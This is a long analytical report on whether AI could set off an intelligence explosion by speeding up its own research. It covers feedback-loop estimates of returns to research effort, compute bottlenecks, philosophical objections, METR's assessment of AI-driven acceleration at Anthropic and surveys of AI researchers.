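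3 + 2.8 + 2.6 + … = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.933) ≈ 45 months

If a drops to 0.4, then r = 0.8. Each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, and the total time grows without limit. The table shows how long each case takes to reach a given efficiency.

| Efficiency compared with the start | Months if r = 1.2 | Months if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 8 | 10 |
| About a thousand times | 22 | 42 |
| About a million times | 34 | 125 |
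| About a billion times | 39 | 293 |
| Infinite | 45 | Never |

The two cases are hard to tell apart at first. After three doublings they differ by little more than a month, and measurements of software efficiency are much too noisy to detect that. Even the slower case produces a thousandfold gain in three and a half years. The same gain would take more than six years at the threefold yearly improvement usually estimated for the period when people did the research. An r below 1 rules out a runaway, but progress could still be very disruptive for years if automation gave research a large enough initial speedup.

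The infinity at month 45 is not a forecast, because the equation must have stopped describing reality by then. By month 42 it gives a trillionfold improvement, with the next doubling due in less than six days. Long before then, limits that the equation leaves out would determine the pace of progress. Training an AI model takes time, experiments have to finish, and chips can do only so much. The equation does support a weaker conclusion, that if r stays above 1, progress speeds up until one of those limits stops it.

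### Estimates of r

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling every year, which puts r at the dividing line of 1.

Tadepalli collected earlier estimates from four sources. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used the history of computer chess. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gave estimates for language models and computer vision. The other two sources came from Forethought. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compared how quickly efficiency doubles in several fields with how quickly research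 inputs grow, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) relied on computer vision.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models, rough calibration | 1 | None given |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
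| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

The central estimates tend to favour acceleration, but most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates in different rows are not fully independent, because they draw on a small literature about a few fields.

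Estimates of r depend heavily on what researchers choose to count. Tadepalli measured research input by the number of staff at leading laboratories, which grew by a factor of roughly 2.4 a year. With the threefold growth that Cunningham and colleagues assumed for staff and computing together, Tadepalli's estimate would fall from 1.07 to about 0.84. Efficiency growth, the other half of the ratio, is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues used a threefold yearly gain, but they also listed an estimate of tenfold when everything that goes into a model is included, which would raise their r from 1 to about 2.1. A researcher could therefore put r above or below 1 without making an obvious mistake.

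Even a precise historical estimate would not show what AI systems could achieve as researchers with a fixed number of chips, because it would describe people doing research with more chips every year.

### How fast and how far

Eth and Davidson asked whether a software explosion could happen if AI had already taken over all AI research. Their range for r, from 1 to 4, implies that it could. But r alone doesn't determine how large the explosion would be, because the loop could accelerate for two months and then reach a limit, or it could continue for years.

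Davidson and Houlden addressed that question by running many simulations that varied r, the initial speed-up from automating the research, and the distance to the effective limits of software. They put about a 60% chance on an explosion that compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% on one that compresses more than ten years into less than one. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, including the gains from more computing power, although all the gains in the simulations come from software. Their most likely outcome is therefore a large jump that reaches limits well short of Vinge's wall.

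The limits are the weakest part of the calculation. The researchers estimated them by interviewing people about how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, and had others review the results. In a comment on Davidson and Houlden's paper, one of its authors called these figures especially speculative and thought the true uncertainty was far wider than in the simulations, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The 60% and 20% are best read as structured guesses by people who have thought about the question longer than most.

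Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* argued that even if a software loop failed, AI could still set off slower-starting explosions by improving chip design and chip production. It suggested that each loop might raise effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in software efficiency) by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Over the next few years, however, the speed of building factories matters far more than these limits.

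### Before AI does all the research

Estimates of r describe a world in which research is already fully automated. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, modelled the period before that, starting from an objection to the standard equation. The equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible.

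Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work each chip does on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks ever faster but then has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same supply of AI labour is spread over more tasks.

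Tadepalli measured capability using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. After removing the share of progress that came from more training compute, Tadepalli calculated a return of 3.45 for capability, compared with only 1.07 for efficiency. Any return above 1 is enough for runaway improvement.

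When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more useful finding is that the result depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for that rate produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Better data from AI companies on this rate would resolve more of the uncertainty than better data on all the other inputs combined.

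The capability figure looks comfortable, but it depends on the model's strong simplifying assumption that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Actual research includes quick decisions that require good judgement and long stretches of routine work. If judgement is what AI lacks, a longer horizon will automate less of the remaining work than the calculation implies.

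Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7. Using an r of 1 and the historical relationship between computing power and the index, they calculated that a one-point gain would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

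Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with reported productivity gains. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which the researchers think is very likely an overestimate. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, so by this calculation the loop wasn't yet sustaining itself.

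The calculation is good evidence against a very strong loop in the recent past, but it can't exclude one that is just beginning. The 9% return is an average, and the paper expects the return per point to be rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent return would be 19%, above the threshold. The threshold also depends on r. At the r of 2.1 that follows from tenfold yearly efficiency gains, it falls to about 7%, below the 9% average.

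### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

AI researchers have to test their ideas for better training methods, and tests use chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. If AI supplies a hundred times as much research labour but no extra chips, most of that labour might be idle while experiments run.

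Economists describe the problem with a production function, a formula for how inputs combine into output. Let L be research labour and C the computing power available for experiments, and start both at 1. If labour can replace computing power, research output R might be:

R = ½L + ½C

If it cannot, output depends on whichever input is scarcer:

R = min(L, C)

If L rises a hundredfold and C stays the same, output rises about fiftyfold in the first case and not at all in the second. Economists rank the many possibilities in between by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. When it is ½, the formula becomes R = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/C). A hundredfold increase in labour then nearly doubles output, and no amount of labour could more than double it. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are called substitutes, and those below 1 are complements.

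The feedback equation assumes that research effort rises in step with S. But if labour and chips are strong complements, effort stops rising once labour is plentiful, and an explosion dies out even though r was above 1 when it began.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which formula is closer to the truth. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two models. Computing power and labour were substitutes in the baseline model but complements in the second, which accounted for the growing size of state-of-the-art AI models.

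The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be to be useful. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, better software lets them run more experiments on the same chips, and cleverer researchers can waste fewer experiments. If a new technique has to be tested at close to full size, each experiment needs more computing power whenever the best models get larger. Data from four companies over ten years isn't enough to choose between these accounts, and Cunningham and colleagues described the findings as inconclusive.

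The 2026 evidence is also mixed. Tadepalli used an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, so human and AI labour are complements across the whole range. An explosion is still possible in that model because the share of work that needs people keeps shrinking. However, Tadepalli left out computing power for experiments, and allowing for a possible shortage of it could only lower the 49% figure.

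OpenAI supplied some evidence on the other side in July 2026, when it reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips running these systems are not available for experiments, so the company presumably thinks the extra AI labour is worth the experiments it gives up. That would not be true if labour were useless without more experiments. But the share may still be small if it started out tiny, and Cunningham and colleagues think the share of spending remains low.

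Training, like experiments, can be a bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that better algorithms had improved efficiency by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some discoveries therefore help only when a company trains a larger model. In the extreme case, AI could keep finding better algorithms with a fixed number of chips but get no further benefit from them without more chips.

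AI might also speed up only part of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such unevenness to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls on whatever AI hasn't improved. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with rapid gains in tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, and slower gains elsewhere. Chalmers raised an earlier version of this concern about programming ability.

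None of these bottlenecks would halt AI progress. The models hold computing power fixed to isolate the software loop, but the world's AI computing capacity has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Even if labour could not replace chips, research could grow roughly as fast as the chip supply. The bottlenecks are a strong objection to an explosion within a few months inside one company's existing data centres, but a much weaker objection to fast progress over several years, especially if revenue from more capable AI pays for more chips.

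### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is the most sustained philosophical attack on the idea that self-improving machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person through accelerating growth. Thorstad argues that the idea's defenders, chiefly Chalmers and Bostrom, have not adequately supported the assumptions about growth on which it rests. He thinks they need to offer a great deal of evidence because the claim is extraordinary.

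Thorstad is doubtful partly because good ideas get harder to find. He cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the regular doubling of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over the same decades, which gives an r of nearly 5 by the measure used for software. Research can therefore remain highly productive even as ideas get much harder to find. The strength of Thorstad's objection depends on how quickly they get harder to find, and the chip industry's figure favours his opponents. It doesn't settle the case for AI software, where estimates of r are much closer to 1.

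Thorstad also points to bottlenecks and physical constraints. A process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and finite energy and materials mean that this growth can't continue indefinitely. Chalmers had accepted that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he argued that foreseeable energy supplies would probably be enough for many generations of machines beyond the human level. Physical limits determine how far an explosion can go, but they are poor evidence that it can't start. Bottlenecks are a better objection, because a shortage of chips for experiments could stop the loop early.

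Another objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the inputs that produce it, such as hardware and software. Thorstad infers this from fields such as chess and weather prediction, where exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady, roughly linear improvement. Defenders can answer that whether improvement looks linear depends on the scale, since chess ratings and benchmark scores have no natural unit. The feedback equation avoids the problem by tracking efficiency rather than intelligence.

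The weakness of that answer is that people care about what AI can do, which a thousandfold gain in efficiency might not change very much. If the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues used continued to hold, a thousandfold gain would add roughly 45 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, nearly three times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. This is linear growth from exponential inputs, as Thorstad describes, but few people would call the gain modest.

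Thorstad is right that Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person is not enough to support the proportionality thesis, and in 2010 there was little other evidence for it. Later estimates of r have supplied some of the missing evidence, and they don't show that the growth assumptions are false. But they fall well short of the standard of proof Thorstad asks for, because changing how researchers count their own staff and chips is enough to reverse the result.

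## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Estimates of r rely on how research responded to effort before AI did much of the work. Measuring how much faster AI makes researchers now is more direct. Studies use three measures. The simplest is how much sooner someone finishes a particular task with AI. *Labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match their output with it. *Acceleration* is the current rate of AI progress divided by an earlier rate. A large gain on single tasks may produce only a small acceleration, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and part of AI's progress comes from training on more chips.

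### From a slowdown to a speed-up

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. Each developer worked through a list of issues, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. In a later analysis, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) wrote that AI had slowed the developers down by about 20% on average, though they thought it had sped them up by about 20%.

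The slowdown result is now out of date because it comes from models of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's generation. The developers misjudged their speed partly because they were inexperienced with AI. But much of the later evidence also consists of people estimating their own speed, and these developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

According to Kwa, METR could no longer run the same kind of trial by 2026 because developers so strongly preferred to use AI. METR (2026) surveyed people about their work instead. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the measure. METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value. On one wording of the question, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. The 1.3x figure refers to roughly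 the period when the trial found a slowdown. The survey covered different people and different work, but the mismatch is a reason to suspect that its other figures are too high as well.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two AI models because people are reluctant to give up AI. The researchers randomly assigned each participant Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model.) Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

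This pilot is more trustworthy than the survey because it didn't rely on people guessing how fast they had worked. It measured only the gain from one model to a later one, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But it tested the method on a small scale and on a single task, and a script's running time is much easier to score than most research.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

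Faster researchers don't guarantee faster progress for a whole company. To measure company-wide progress, METR needed internal data, which Anthropic supplied. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR depends on donations, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

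METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the team held this view. The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR placed each model, including those Anthropic never released, on a timeline and compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

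| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, with 1.3x or 3x no surprise |

A rate of 1.9x means that Anthropic made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in this estimate. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. It also relies on a single assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions give rates from 1.1x, which would be almost no speedup, to 2.9x. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

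METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4x when it included other developers. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, so part of the apparent acceleration would come from a poor baseline. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the mixed comparison misleading. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which would make any later improvement look larger. Its models now get close to full marks on many of the benchmarks, so their scores depend on fewer and fewer hard questions.

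METR also estimated how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

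AI was mostly helping people at this stage. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

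Readers can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check but said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

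Other details affect how far to trust METR's judgement. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR pointed out that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. On the other hand, METR's finding seems to have differed from what it expected. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

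The public evidence alone suggests that the acceleration is real but poorly measured. The claim that AI caused most of it depends on METR's reading of documents that outsiders cannot see.

### The difference between 1.97 and 2

METR published a second document the same day, on whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, defined as a doubling of its pace that AI plausibly caused. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It suggested that "roughly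 two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then. That is more cautious than Cotra's conclusion that Anthropic has crossed it. METR's interval is too wide to distinguish 1.97x from 2x, so a policy that depends on the difference leaves the company a lot of discretion.

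METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in a May review of the company's February risk report. The review found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before AI could automate research entirely. METR went on to study this possibility.

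### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra calculated their speedup in three steps, starting from METR's result.

The first step is to separate the contributions of algorithms and chips to effective compute. Cotra assumes that AI speeds up only algorithmic progress while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so algorithms have to supply all of the extra growth. If each used to add one doubling a year, for a total of two, then reaching four requires algorithms to add three, or three times their old rate. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the growth from the start, 2.5 times their old rate would be enough. Cotra puts the required speedup in algorithmic progress at about 2.5x to 3x, then widens the range to 2x to 3x because METR's figure and AI's share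 of it are both uncertain.

The second step allows for experiments, which need chips as well as people. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If only labour speeds up, it has to rise by the square of the required gain, or about 4x to 9x.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, because faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. Cotra assumes that the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more uplift to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the necessary labour uplift would be about 10x, although substantially more or less would be plausible.

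Cotra compares a 10x uplift to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside. This is a bigger gain than giving every researcher nine colleagues, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar, demanding definition. Under it, a 4x uplift means that a company would be just as happy with no AI at all if its technical staff could do everything, meetings included, four times as fast. The post responds to Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain, which it describes as very unlikely to be true in this sense.

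Cotra points out that 10x is close to the roughly 12x that Anthropic's staff report. This is weak confirmation, because the 12x is an average from informal polls on the workplace chat service Slack, in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. Self-reports can also be too high, as the developers in the 2025 trial felt faster than they were.

The calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who sharply shortened their timeline forecasts after METR's assessment, estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that the assessment implies a 1.7x acceleration due to AI alone. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to that figure and others within METR's range, assuming that algorithms previously supplied half to two-thirds of the growth.

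| Acceleration due to AI | Required speed-up in algorithmic progress | Required labour uplift, before ideas get harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.45x to 1.6x | 2.1x to 2.6x |
| 1.4x | 1.6x to 1.8x | 2.6x to 3.2x |
| 1.7x | 2.05x to 2.4x | 4.2x to 5.8x |
| 2x | 2.5x to 3x | 6.3x to 9x |
| 3x | 4x to 5x | 16x to 25x |

The result also depends on the assumptions in the first two steps. If algorithms had supplied nine-tenths of the growth, they would need to speed up by only about 2.1x to double the total, and the required labour uplift would fall to about 4.5x before the third step. Changing the weights of computing power and labour in experiments from 50–50 to 60–40 in favour of computing power would raise that uplift to about 6.5x.

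### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa had already estimated labour uplift at Anthropic in July, starting from the company's figure of eight times as much code as before 2025. Coding is only part of research, so Kwa used a standard economic formula to convert code into research output:

labour uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

With researchers spending half their time on code, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8x, assuming AI doesn't help with anything else.

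The formula also assumes that coding can replace other research work moderately well, but Kwa found that changing this assumption makes little difference to the uplift. If coding is a poor replacement, with an elasticity of substitution of ½, researchers would shift their time towards other work. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast, for an uplift of about 2.75x. If coding is a very good replacement, with an elasticity of 3, researchers would spend nearly all their time on it. Making it about 4.2 times as fast would then be enough, for an uplift of about 3.1x.

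If AI helps less with the code that matters most, the estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers who worked both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to around 2x. Researchers may also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5x from coding agents alone, and he noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

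Kwa and Cotra nearly agree on how labour affects the speed of research, despite the gap between 2.5x and Cotra's 10x. Using a formula from Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than computing power, Kwa calculated that doubling the speed of research takes an uplift of about 3.5x. Cotra's second step would give 4x. Most of the remaining gap comes from Cotra's other steps, which allow for growth in training compute and for ideas getting harder to find.

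Kwa's data come from the spring, while METR's assessment describes October. Cotra's first two steps would convert an uplift of 2.5x into an overall speedup of only 1.3x to 1.4x, near the bottom of METR's range. Both central estimates can be right only if AI became much more useful within a few months or helps a great deal with work other than coding. Either is possible, but an acceleration below 2x would explain the difference just as well.

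### Tasks that a computer can mark

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and AI companies train their models heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check. Research progress also depends on choosing what to try, which is much harder to score.

METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents evidence from public models on abilities that matter for AI research. It updates METR's time-horizon chart with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays coverage by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found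 none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AECI points also do not directly measure how much useful work a model can take over. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real office tasks at Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index. This is weak evidence about the rate of improvement, since a model can improve twice as fast as before and still fall short.

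### Naam's question and the unreleased models

In September 2026, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam published an article titled "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" Mowshowitz disagrees with Naam but accepts that anyone looking only at released models could see no change in pace except a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than its earlier Opus line.

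METR's data on unreleased models make it harder to explain the acceleration as a one-time jump. Including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to about 1.9x, and the new data points continued the steeper trend after Mythos. Brinsa also reports that the newer internal models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

A jump could still explain part of the increase. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data well. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and inferred that they were versions of the same underlying models. If so, the chart contains fewer independent data points than it seems. The later data count against the simplest form of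 Naam's objection, that there was only a jump, but the size of the lasting acceleration remains uncertain.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based forecasts with OpenAI and Google data on how AI performs in real work inside those companies. Extending METR's time horizons with scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index suggested that by 1 September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculated that this was 133 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times as long as the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

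Some of this gap may come from comparing different models, since the ratios fell to 33 and 41 when Naam used the same models on both sides. His article also discusses the objections that the index may not be the ideal measure, that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may simply be far ahead. Even a 33-fold gap is strong evidence that benchmark horizons exaggerate what AI can do unaided in a real company. It is weaker evidence about acceleration at Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. Naam called the failure to publish them irresponsible for a company that says it is about to cross such a threshold.

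### A one-off speed-up or a compounding one

Even if METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast, an intelligence explosion would still require the pace to keep rising. Each gain in AI ability would have to more than offset the growing difficulty of the research problems.

The rival explanation is that Anthropic's progress sped up once, for ordinary reasons. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's thread that still receives new posts, made this case after METR's assessment appeared. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited AI agents with that change, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Each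 company's rate of progress therefore doubled once and was roughly steady before and after. On this reading, Anthropic sped up because it adopted the same training method later than OpenAI did.

This fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. The disagreement with METR is about why Anthropic's progress has stayed fast since then. Cotra interprets the assessment to mean that AI is probably the main reason models are still improving at the faster pace, but notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

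The benchmark scores don't yet show whether progress sped up once or is still accelerating. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 AECI points a year. If the speed-up happened once, scores would rise another 29 points over the next year. If the rate instead doubles smoothly over each year, they would rise about 42. After six months the gains would be about 15 and 17 points, a difference too small to detect when analyses already range from 1.1x to 2.9x. It would be much easier to see by the end of the year.

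A speed-up can also fade, because by Cotra's third step a fixed amount of AI help would give a burst of progress that slowed as the easy ideas ran out. AI help must therefore keep growing just to hold the pace at 2x, and must grow faster still for the speed-up to compound. Kwa's figures for code output per person at Anthropic give a rough picture of the trend. Output was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in roughly the first half of the second quarter. Kwa's simplest formula takes the square root of these figures, which gives uplifts of about 1.6x, 2.4x and 2.8x. The uplift grew over this period, but these numbers don't show its growth speeding up.

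More direct evidence would include estimates of how quickly Anthropic finds better algorithms and details of what slows its researchers down. METR saw both during its eleven weeks, but Bot Mutiny lists them among the evidence that METR could not describe publicly.

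## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys give a broader view than METR's evidence about one company, Anthropic, or the modelling, much of which comes from a few groups that already take an intelligence explosion seriously. They reach thousands of AI researchers, though few specialise in the question. The typical respondent thought vastly superhuman AI was unlikely within two years of human-level AI, but more likely than not within thirty. That answer barely changed between 2016 and 2023.

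### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Early polls mostly asked whether machines would ever match people. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 2006 poll at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years.

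In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups to find out what researchers expected to happen after machines reached human-level intelligence. They avoided the terms "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which people associate with particular camps, and coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead. They defined it as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as "a typical human".

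For the takeoff question, respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and estimate how likely it was that, within 2 years and within 30 years of that point, a machine intelligence would exist that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human" across most lines of work. They could choose probabilities in steps of 1%.

| Group | Replies | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
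|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 10% | 75% |

The overall figure of 75% depends heavily on which groups were surveyed. Attendees of a conference on AGI gave 42% of the replies and were far more confident than anyone else. Müller and Bostrom had also organised or hosted the conferences from which they drew the first two groups. The Greek researchers and the most cited authors are closer to the mainstream of technical AI, and put the chance of superintelligence within 30 years at about 50%, but together they gave only 55 replies.

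The average answer to the two-year question was 19%, nearly double the median, so a minority must have thought a rapid jump quite likely.

### The AI Impacts surveys

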